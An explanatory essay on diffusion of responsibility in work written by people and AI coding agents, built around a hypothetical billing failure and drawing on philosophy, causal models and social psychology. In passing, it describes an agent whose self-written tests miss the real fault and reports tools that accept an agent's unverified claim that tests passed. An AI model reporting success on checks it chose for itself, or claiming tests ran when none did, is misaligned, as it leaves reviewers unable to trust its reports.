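# Diffusion of responsibility in work written jointly by people and AI

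## What does it mean to be responsible for work that people and AI wrote together?

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task when others share it. Social psychologists described it in the late 1960s, after experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others could hear it too. In joint work, a person may similarly read a document less closely if they know a colleague will look at it later. In the last two years, AI systems have begun contributing to much of this work by drafting software, court filings, reports and medical notes, and by commenting on other people's drafts. An AI system can write part of the work or check it, but it cannot lose a job or pay damages. The people involved may each assume that someone else checked the work, and when it fails it can be hard to say who should answer for it.

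### One change, from request to failure

Suppose a company posts contact lenses to its customers every month and charges their cards on the first. A product manager, whose job is to decide what the software should do, asks for a button that lets customers pause deliveries while they are away. An engineer picks up the request, types four sentences into a coding agent, and goes to a meeting. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and writes a change with little step-by-step direction. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define it as a large language model combined with a harness, the surrounding program that lets the model use tools. A change is a proposed alteration that people check and then accept or reject as a unit. The engineer is the requester of this change because she set the agent to work.

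The agent adds a "paused" mark to the customer's record and changes the delivery program to skip anyone with that mark. It writes tests to check that a paused customer gets no parcel, and they all pass. It then submits everything as a pull request, a proposed software change that goes through review before it joins the main code. A separate AI system, which the company uses to review every pull request, posts one comment about a confusing name and another about a date that might be missing. The agent fixes both problems.

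After lunch, one of the engineer's colleagues opens the pull request. He sees nine changed files, passing tests and two resolved comments, reads the parts that look hard, and presses a button to approve the change. The engineer merges it into the main code, and by evening the company's servers are running it.

Nobody has looked at the billing program, which is elsewhere in the code base and has a different owner (the named person or team that must answer for a piece of work and maintain it). The program does not read the new mark, so on the first of the next month it charges 2,300 customers who had paused their deliveries. The complaints reach the engineer on call for faults that morning, who has never seen this code. He switches the button off and starts on the refunds.

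The next day, everyone has a reasonable explanation. The product manager didn't write down that paused customers should not be charged because it seemed too obvious. The engineer assumed that her colleague, who once worked on billing, would notice any billing problems. The colleague assumed that the engineer had tried the button before asking for a review, and the AI reviewer had reported no serious problems.

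### Five meanings of "responsible"

In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) argues that "We all built it together" would be a true but useless answer to the question of who was responsible. In his hypothetical example, a language model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system, a developer approves the code without paying close attention, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo asks separately who produced the faulty expression, who should have caught it, who must restore the service, and who owed the student a working service in the first place. These questions can have different answers. At the lens company, "responsible" covers at least five things.

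Being responsible can mean having caused the outcome. The agent wrote the lines, and Camargo holds that a review does not change who produced them. That seems right about authorship, but people can also cause an outcome without writing any of the code. The customers would have kept their money if the product manager had mentioned payment or the colleague had withheld his approval. One could even argue that no line in the change is wrong, since the delivery program does what the engineer asked, and that the fault lies in how it interacts with another program. Camargo also points out that an investigator could trace a fault back to the model's training data, but that this would not make everyone along the way equally responsible.

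Being responsible can also mean having the task. Many organisations chart tasks with a RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each one. In that chart, "responsible" means only doing the work, so an agent can be responsible. Ververs and colleagues applied the chart to four experienced programmers who had published accounts of their work with agents in 2025. The programmers kept nearly all tasks for themselves, gave a few to the agent and shared a few others, such as research. At the lens company, the agent's task was to write the code, the colleague's was to review it, and the on-call engineer's was to get the service working again, but nobody had the task of making sure that a paused customer would not pay.

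Another sense of responsibility is accountability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Ververs and colleagues conclude from the same four cases that an agent can never be accountable, and the programmers they surveyed in August and September 2026 seem to agree. Among 242 respondents, both users and non-users of coding agents agreed almost unanimously that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The users agreed just as widely that those mistakes can come from the agent, a human or both, so they distinguished causing a mistake from being accountable for it. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most of those who named a country worked in Germany, but the agreement was so strong that a better sample would be unlikely to reverse the result.

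The larger difficulty is that "developers" is plural, so the near-consensus that some human must answer does not settle which one. That question does not come up for a programmer working alone, and most of the respondents worked alone or in teams of up to ten. It does come up at the lens company, where the engineer gave the instructions and merged the change, the colleague approved it, and the billing team owns the program that took the money.

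A person may have to answer for a problem without deserving blame for it. The head of engineering, for example, may have to explain the charges to the board despite having done nothing wrong. Whether the colleague deserves blame depends on what he could have known, how much time he had and whether anyone had told him that he was responsible for checking billing. Camargo's test for assigning responsibility requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two. The colleague contributed because his approval let the change through. His duty is less clear if the company's rule requires only that somebody approve each change, without specifying what the approver must have read. The on-call engineer has the most to do for a morning, but he meets no part of the test, and he did nothing to cause the charges.

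The last kind of responsibility is legal liability. The customers bought their lenses from the company, so they will seek refunds from it, and it may well owe them even if nobody inside it behaved badly. Whether the company could recover anything from the agent's supplier depends on the contract between the two firms.

The five meanings of responsibility therefore apply to different parties. The agent is responsible only in that it helped to cause the charges and had a task. The on-call engineer has only a task. The company is liable, and the head of engineering must answer to the board for code that she may never have opened. Blame is the hardest to place, and people in the next day's meeting may well switch between meanings without noticing. "It was your pull request," for example, describes a task or a record but sounds like an accusation.

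### Three ways in which responsibility thins

People can feel less responsible for work they share, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A closely related effect is social loafing, or putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Loafing happens before anything has failed. The colleague who read only the hard-looking parts, because the tests had passed and an AI reviewer had already been through the files, may be an example. He may also just have been busy, which is one reason psychologists study the effect in experiments rather than relying on anecdotes.

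Observers can also be unable to assign responsibility. Suppose everyone at the lens company had felt fully responsible for the job, and an investigator later learned every detail of what they did. She might still find that each person did a defensible share of the work, and that no one's share was large enough to justify blaming them for 2,300 wrongful charges. Political theorists call this difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome many people contributed to the problem of many hands. More facts would not help her. She needs a principle for dividing responsibility for the outcome among the contributors, or a reason to think it can't be divided.

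Records can also fail to show who did what. Depending on how the company set up its tools, the pull request may carry the engineer's name even though the agent wrote every line. The approval's timestamp shows that the colleague pressed a button at 2.14, but not what he read. The engineer has closed the chat window that contained her four sentences, so nobody can check whether she mentioned payment. The finished code can't show this either because, as Camargo notes, different histories of production can lead to the same program. Better logging cannot solve the investigator's problem because, as he adds, even a complete record would leave open what each participant's duties were.

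These problems are separate enough that fixing one may not fix the others. A company could log every keystroke and still have reviewers who think checking is someone else's job. An engineer could feel responsible for a fault that no record connects to her. Sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person that work may proceed. Requiring it clearly improves the record, but may not make that person read the work more carefully.

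The evidence divides along the same lines, and very few findings bear on all three kinds of thinning at once. A laboratory experiment on effort can show something about what people feel and do, but little about whom a court or a manager should hold to account. Philosophical arguments about many hands concern whether anyone can justly be blamed, whatever the people involved felt. Studies of code repositories rely on records, which show how many changes were approved but not how much attention reviewers paid. The survey by Ververs and colleagues is narrower still, because it shows what developers believe about accountability but not whether they check an agent's work as though they would have to answer for it.

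### How much work this concerns

By late 2026 the lens company's way of working is not unusual. On GitHub, the world's largest site for storing and reviewing code, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that the percentage refers to first drafts, not lines of code, so people may have rewritten much of the code before merging it. 87% of agents' pull requests changed several files, compared with 79% of the rest, which can mean more for a reviewer to read.

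GitHub could count only the agents it could detect, so the true share is probably higher. The problem of records also affects the industry as a whole. Some agent-written code carries no identifying signature, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) deals with how to recognise such code.

Developers' own estimates point the same way. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that about 47% of their recent work code was written entirely by agents. The figure is rough, since respondents chose from broad bands and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%. Habits also vary a lot, with around 22% of developers leaving more than four-fifths of their code to agents.

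Neither figure measures how closely anyone reads the result. An estimate from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, comes closer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic sells these tools and uses them unusually heavily, so most workplaces surely haven't reached this point. But past a certain volume nobody can read everything, so somebody has to decide what goes unread, and there may be no record of that decision.

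The same researchers found that Anthropic was closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts as agents spread through the company, so the question applies well beyond code. A lawyer may sign a court filing whose citations a junior found with an AI assistant and a partner skimmed. A doctor may sign a note that software drafted from a recording of the consultation. A scientific paper can have a dozen authors, one of whom had a chatbot write the methods section. A signature in these fields has a longer history and means more than a click on an approval button, but there is usually much less record of who wrote what.

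## Can everyone do their part and no one be responsible?

Everyone in the lens company's meeting had a reasonable explanation, yet 2,300 customers had paid for deliveries they had paused. Governments faced this problem long before software teams did. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands while writing about the many officials who contribute to a modern state's decisions.

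People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson, a political theorist, thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. At the lens company, that would mean blaming the head of engineering or the on-call engineer, neither of whom did anything wrong. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) instead judges people one at a time, holding them responsible for an outcome to the extent that they caused it, knew what they were doing and had a choice.

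*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines excuses that get in the way of assigning responsibility. Suppose the colleague says that if he hadn't approved the change, someone else would have. That may well be true, since approvers are often interchangeable. But anyone else who approved it could say the same. The excuse depends on there being someone else who would have been responsible, and if everyone may use it, there is no such person. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same.

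Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can be responsible even if she did not foresee that this change would charge these customers, as long as she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, for example because she rewarded people for finishing quickly. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no individual is responsible for 2,300 wrongful charges, but a smaller failure was that nobody looked up which other programs depend on the customer record, and only two or three people could have prevented that.

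Thompson admits that even after investigators have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm can be far greater than all the individual faults put together. He proposes giving particular people the job of watching for defects in how the organisation works and getting them fixed. If they fail, it is clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. These overseers need to be independent but also know the organisation well, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. Thompson notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people, though with better-defined duties.

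The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later defined the problem more strictly. According to a review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. Thompson was concerned with how hard it is to find the responsible person, but under this definition no such person exists. The lens company has Thompson's difficulty. It has the stricter problem only if nobody involved could reasonably have been expected to think of billing, which seems doubtful because the request was to pause a paid subscription.

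### What computers add

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability in computing that co-author Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, described in 1996. In her account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault, and they are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. The first barrier is "many hands", where so many people contribute that it is hard to see who caused the harm. Second, developers can treat bugs as unavoidable, which makes it hard to see any fault. Third, people can blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, which draws attention away from the humans who could answer for the harm. Fourth, companies can own software without being liable for it, often because users accepted terms that ruled out liability.

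All four barriers could come up in the lens company's meeting. The engineer might say that every program has bugs, or that the agent missed the billing program. If the company complains to the agent's supplier, it may find that it agreed to terms that rule out any claim. These barriers are much older than coding agents, and Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* uses them to explain a series of accidents with a radiation therapy machine in the 1980s. Cooper and colleagues think that programs that learn from data strengthen these barriers by making it less clear who is responsible and what counts as a fault.

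But blame is only one way to make somebody answer. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior or a parliament, to which the actor must answer. An actor that can't face consequences is only passing on information, so a coding agent that explains its change at length is still not accountable.

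Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all others, or judge each person by what they contributed. He thinks judging individual contributions is fairest, but it requires knowing who did what.

Cooper and colleagues add that a person may be accountable for a harm they did not cause, because of their rank or because they can explain it. So somebody can have to account for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on Bovens to say that any arrangement for accountability has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. The lens company had settled none of these for a change that affects two teams' programs. If nobody there has to account for the charges, the most likely reason is that nobody arranged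 for it, and the company could do so without first solving the moral problem.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it. People ordinarily answer for a machine because they control it. If the machine keeps learning while it is in use, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, so blaming either of them would be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself. The argument relies on the common view, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, that it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided.

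Matthias's argument fits a self-driving car better than a pull request. The engineer couldn't predict exactly what the agent would write, but the code didn't change while people read it, they could take as long as they wanted, and it had no effect until two people approved it. In principle, review gives people back the control that Matthias thinks they have lost, so his argument applies to jointly written work only if the reviewers can't really review it.

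The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, and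 the workers who tested the valves had been following instructions that cut corners.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the public story concentrated on them and left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. She offers this case and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is. It is easy to imagine the same thing happening at the lens company, where the colleague is named on the approval but no one is named as having decided to rely on one quick reading by one person.

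### How much responsibility does one approval carry?

Thompson treats causing an outcome as a yes-or-no matter, and people differ in responsibility mainly because some had more choice or knew more. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure the causal part as well. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change to make the act decisive. If the act did not contribute to the outcome, the degree is 0.

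The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so each of them has a degree of 1.

Approvals work in much the same way. Suppose a change merges as soon as it has enough of them:

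- **Two required, two given.** Either approver could have stopped the merge by holding back. k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.
- **Two required, three given.** No approver could have stopped it alone. One of the others would have had to hold back as well, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.
- **One required, four given.** All three of the others would have had to hold back before the fourth person's approval mattered, so k is 3 and each has a degree of 1/4.

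In general, if the rule requires r approvals and people give g of them, each approver's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+g−r). The degree depends only on the surplus, g−r, and each surplus approval lowers every approver's degree. If ten people approve and all ten approvals are required, each person has a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so two required approvers have a degree of 1 each, which adds up to 2.

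Chockler and Halpern point out that a low degree of responsibility can be good news for an engineer, because it means the system does not depend on any single component. When a change has more approvals than it needs, however, it means the merge no longer depends on any single reviewer. Three of the four reviewers could have had doubts and said nothing, and the change would still have gone through.

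These figures apply if reviewers could only approve or stay silent. If the tool let any reviewer block a change by objecting, each of the four could have stopped it alone, and each would have a degree of 1. On this measure, a company could therefore remove the dilution while keeping all its reviewers.

Degree of responsibility can also depend on timing. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and that Suzy's hits it first. In a simple model that leaves out the order, each throw has a degree of 1/2. In a more detailed model, Billy's throw is not a cause at all, and Suzy's has a degree of 1 or 1/2 depending on which hypothetical situations the model allows. Similarly, if the first approval merges a change, anyone who approves it later has a degree of 0. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that the answer depends on the model and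 considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model fits the facts instead of what "cause" means.

A more serious limitation is that the measure ignores what people knew. A reviewer who studied every line has the same degree of responsibility as one who read nothing. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by defining a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not whose it is. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

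Suppose the lens company's colleague was the only approver, and he thought the change had a 2% chance of charging customers wrongly. His degree of blame for the charges is 0.02. If a careful reading would have raised his estimate to 60%, his degree of blame is 0.6 when judged by what he should have known. With these invented numbers, his blame depends mostly on whether he had a duty to read carefully, which the formula can't settle. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral judgement.

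The measure has some experimental support as a description of how observers judge responsibility. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested a version of it using a game in which groups counted triangles. It was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to individuals than just asking whether each player had made the difference. That does not mean that a reviewer in a group of four feels a quarter as responsible, or reads a quarter as carefully.

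### When nobody understands what they approve

All of this assumes that approvers could have understood the change if they had tried. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that coding agents can make that impossible. They call someone's formal right to make a decision authority. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision would do and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it. Even an expert can lack capacity if she is too busy. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. In symbols, for a decision D and every person or other entity E:

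Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Romanchuk and Bondar then compare two rates. G is the number of changes that need approval each day, and H is the number that a reviewer can properly verify. As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand everything he approves. But a company can raise G almost without limit by running more agents, while H grows at best in line with the number of reviewers. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, reviewers have too little time per change to understand any of them properly. They keep approving changes, but rely on substitutes such as a green tick from the automated tests.

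Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. After a failure, an investigator can go from the reviewer to the tests, then to the agent's own report that it had finished, without finding anyone who both allowed the change and understood it.

Their most surprising claim is that adding automated tests makes the problem worse. More tests produce more green ticks, which are quicker to read than code, so a reviewer with no extra time looks at the code less. As the team gets used to working this way, reviewers become less familiar with the code, and H itself falls.

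The argument is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar say it needs no data because the conclusion follows from their assumptions. They don't estimate τ either, because they say only its existence matters. For any H, some G is large enough to overwhelm it, but a team with three reviewers and five agents can't tell from this whether it has a problem. They also assert, without really showing, that review collapses suddenly at the threshold, though a reviewer with half as much time might just miss more faults.

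A high G doesn't have to produce ritual review either, because changes could wait in a queue until someone has time for them. They go through without waiting because the organisation, as Romanchuk and Bondar assume, prefers speed to careful checking. Somebody chose or allowed this, probably with the authority to do so and a fair idea of what would follow. So even if there is a responsibility vacuum around each approval, there isn't one around the policy that produced it. Thompson's overseers would be the obvious people to answer for that policy.

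The claim about tests depends heavily on what counts as verification. Romanchuk and Bondar stipulate that looking at test results without understanding the change is not meaningful verification, however reliable the tests are. But a good test can be better evidence than a careful reading. The lens company's fault came from a program that the change did not touch, so the colleague could have read all nine files closely and still missed it. A test that paused a customer and then ran the monthly billing would have caught it. A reviewer who knew what such a test covered could explain to a forum why he approved the change. That would be enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, even if he had not worked out what every line did.

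Romanchuk and Bondar have a good answer to part of this. Tests check only what somebody thought to specify, so passing them does not show that they were the right tests. The lens company's agent wrote its own tests, which passed because they covered parcels and not payments. Romanchuk and Bondar also describe software that accepts an agent's statement that its tests passed as proof that they did, even though there may be no tests at all.

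Research on reviewers is mixed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier studies and reports that automated builds and tests caught failures before reviewers saw them, which left the people who accept changes free to concentrate on design. That is roughly the opposite of what Romanchuk and Bondar predict, although those studies mostly date from before coding agents, when G was much lower. The paper also cites evidence that reviewers with AI assistance find a greater number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, so some automated help may draw reviewers' attention to the wrong places. The case for trusting tests doesn't carry over to AI reviewers, because a test runs the code, while an AI reviewer's comment is an opinion about it.

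Romanchuk and Bondar give companies three options. A company can slow its agents down until people can keep up. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system instead of for each change. Or it can let automated systems release changes on their own authority and accept the results as the organisation's liability, though they concede that this only makes the responsibility vacuum official. The second option is the most interesting because it is in tension with the rest of their argument. If a named person can be responsible for a hundred changes without understanding each one, then responsibility never strictly required understanding each one. They could reply that she has to understand the process that produces the changes. That seems right, but it also means that a company can keep someone responsible even when agents produce changes faster than people can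 check them, if it chooses the right thing for her to be responsible for.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Thompson and others were too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. One reason to agree is that many apparent gaps come from too strict a test of causation. When four people approve a change that needed one approval, no single approval made the difference, so all four would be excused under a simple test. None would be excused under Thompson's amended test, or under Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/4. Each of the four could also have refused to approve what they had not read.

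This deals well with surplus approvals, but not with missing knowledge. The product manager knew that customers expected not to pay, but knew nothing about the code. The billing team knew how its program worked, but had never heard of the pause button. If it was reasonable for each of them not to know the rest, then they all caused the charges and none was at fault. A sceptic about gaps has to show that somebody should have combined what they knew. That is often possible, but it requires facts about who had which duty, which a better theory of causation can't provide.

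Another argument is that people can share responsibility without any of them having less of it. Two burglars who need each other to lift a safe are both fully responsible for the theft, just as two required approvers both have a degree of 1. Thompson likewise says that one official can be more responsible than another without the two dividing up a bill for compensation. This is hard to fault as a point about what people deserve. It is less helpful for large harms that come from many small lapses, because each person can be fully responsible for a lapse that is not nearly as bad as the result.

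Others accept that responsibility gaps occur but deny that AI makes them inevitable. *Diffused responsibility*, an article about AI systems that advise doctors, attributes them to badly managed diffusion. When nobody has decided who answers for what, people may eventually become afraid to act, and harmed patients may struggle to get compensation. Its remedy is to manage the diffusion early. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* goes further and argues that, under certain conditions, a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them, much as institutions assign shares of income and wealth. On that view, the lens company could close its gap by announcing in advance who answers for changes that affect billing.

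This has two difficulties. First, someone needs the standing to assign responsibility, and *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that loose networks of firms with no clear hierarchy often build automated cars. Software is similar. The lens company can give duties to its own staff, but not to the agent's supplier or to the volunteers who maintain free code that it uses. Second, the assignment has to be fair. A company can make anyone answer for anything by naming them as responsible, but if that person has no time to check the work and no power to stop it, the company has built a moral crumple zone. An assignment closes the gap only if it gives the person enough control to make blame reasonable.

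Incentives can undermine even a fair assignment of responsibility. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024) presents an economic model of a team whose members care about their reputations. When the whole team is jointly responsible, members can free-ride, relying on the others to protect everyone's reputation. Naming one person as responsible can solve this in the model, but only if all the other members are safe from punishment. This condition is awkward for the sceptics who think that responsibility can be shared without loss. If the lens company named the colleague as the person who answers for billing faults and then disciplined the engineer as well, it might be treating both as they deserve, but it would also bring back the free-riding.

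## Do people check less carefully when a colleague or a machine also checks?

In that economic model, team members free-ride because they benefit from it. Psychologists have tested whether real people do something similar, first with bystanders at an emergency and later with people who share a task. Only a few of their experiments involve checking someone else's work, and fewer still involve a machine.

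### Bystanders at an emergency

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. The story was wrong, but commentators blamed the witnesses' reported inaction on apathy and city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses mattered more than their character.

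Experimenters put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. Each student believed that one, two or five others were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

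When students thought that they alone could hear the man, 85% reported the seizure before his microphone cut out. That fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening and 31% when they thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help.

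The man having the seizure needs at least one listener to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the students' figures, it is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the extra listeners almost exactly make up for each one's lower chance of helping. But they don't make up for the delay. After 45 seconds, a single listener had helped about half the time, while Darley and Latané calculated that nobody in a group of five would have helped by then.

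Later research has made the effect look less general. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, perhaps because people recognise them as emergencies sooner, and among bystanders who knew each other. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. According to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), at least one bystander stepped in in nine out of ten conflicts, and usually three or four did.

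The effect is strongest when there is no obvious emergency, and a faulty pull request is closer to that kind of situation. The lens company's change, for example, looked much like a sound one. But reviewers usually know each other, which should weaken the effect.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with confusion or embarrassment. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game from economics and sociology, each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays a cost c that is smaller than b. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. If everybody stays passive with probability q, a person who stays passive gets b unless all the others do too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. People will sometimes act and sometimes not only if both choices are equally good:

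b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the burden of acting is a tenth as large as the benefit. A person alone will always act. With two people, each stays passive 10% of the time, so nobody acts 1% of the time. With five people, each stays passive 56% of the time. The chance that nobody acts rises to 5.6%, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. Darley and Latané's students were also less willing to act in larger groups, but their figures don't show a rise in the chance that nobody acts. With only 13 students tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes, the experiment could not have detected a difference of five percentage points.

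When the model is applied to code review, b is what the reviewer personally gains when somebody catches a fault, which may be far less than what the company gains. The colleague at the lens company risked little more than an awkward meeting over the 2,300 wrongful charges. If reading the billing program would have taken him all afternoon, the effort c may have been larger than b, and then he would not have read it even as the only reviewer.

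The calculation also assumes that nobody knows who will act. If everyone knows whose turn it is, that person has a reason to act because nobody else will, and the others can safely do nothing. The chance that nobody acts then falls to zero, however large the group is.

### Shouting, clapping and other shared work

A reviewer nearly always does something, unlike a bystander, who may not help at all, so the question is how hard the reviewer tries. The oldest evidence on this comes from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who asked men to pull on a rope. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, while eight men together pulled with 248, about half of what they could do separately. Some of that loss could have come from pulling at different moments, so it does not prove that anybody tried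 less hard.

Latané and his colleagues first found a similar loss with noise. They asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure their members produced alone, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. Sound waves can cancel each other out, so in a second experiment the students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting. On some trials, a student believed others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. He shouted 82% as loudly as he did when he knew he was alone if he thought he had one partner, and 74% as loudly if he thought he had five. Other people's timing could not affect these figures, so the students must have been making less effort. Latané and his colleagues estimated that loafing accounted for about half of the total loss in real groups, and poor coordination for the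 rest.

The researchers offered several explanations for why students made less noise in groups. The students may have expected others to slack off and so held back themselves, or they may have aimed to make enough noise rather than as much as possible. The explanation most relevant to review is that nobody could tell how much noise each student made. When n people share the credit equally, each gets only 1/n of the reward for any extra effort. Pull requests partly solve this problem because they record which colleague approved a change, but they don't record how much effort he put into reading it.

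*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises the results of a 1993 review in which the psychologists Karau and Williams combined the existing experiments on loafing. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect a partner to do well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A second check duplicates the first by design, and the temptation to loaf should be stronger the more a reviewer trusts the first checker.

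A larger meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), combined 622 comparisons between working alone and working in a team, and found no overall effect on effort. People tried harder in some teams and less hard in others, depending mainly on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with teammates. Whether they could be evaluated also mattered. The researchers had expected the meaningfulness of the task to matter too, but it did not.

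Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) argue that psychologists came to see loafing as almost inevitable partly because they relied so much on laboratory experiments. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues found evidence of extra effort in teams, partly by reanalysing 302,576 swims from individual and relay races. But a relay team needs every swimmer, and each one is timed in public. A second reviewer's work is dispensable whenever the first reviewer has done a good job, and nobody times or scores their reading. The absence of an average effect across all teams is therefore weak evidence that reviewers don't loaf, because reviewing has the features that tend to produce loafing.

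### How much loafing would cancel out a second check?

A second check can still be useful when reviewers loaf. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the basic arithmetic. If a reviewer working alone catches 70% of faults, an equally good and fully independent second reviewer would catch 70% of the remaining 30%, bringing the total to 91%. A third such reviewer would raise it to 97.3%.

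Loafing would cancel the gain from the second reviewer only if each became so careless that the pair caught 70%, the same share that one reviewer catches alone. If x is the share that each then catches, 1 − (1 − x)² = 0.7, which makes x about 45%, so both reviewers would have to lose more than a third of their effectiveness. For better reviewers, a smaller decline cancels the gain. If each catches 95% alone, the gain disappears when both fall to 78%, a loss of less than a fifth.

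If only the second reviewer checks less carefully, the pair can't do worse than the first reviewer alone. If the first catches 70% of the errors and the second catches 20% of the rest, together they catch 76%. A second check does harm only if the first person relaxes because of it. Something like this happened at the lens company, where the engineer left billing problems for the colleague to notice while the colleague assumed she had tried the button.

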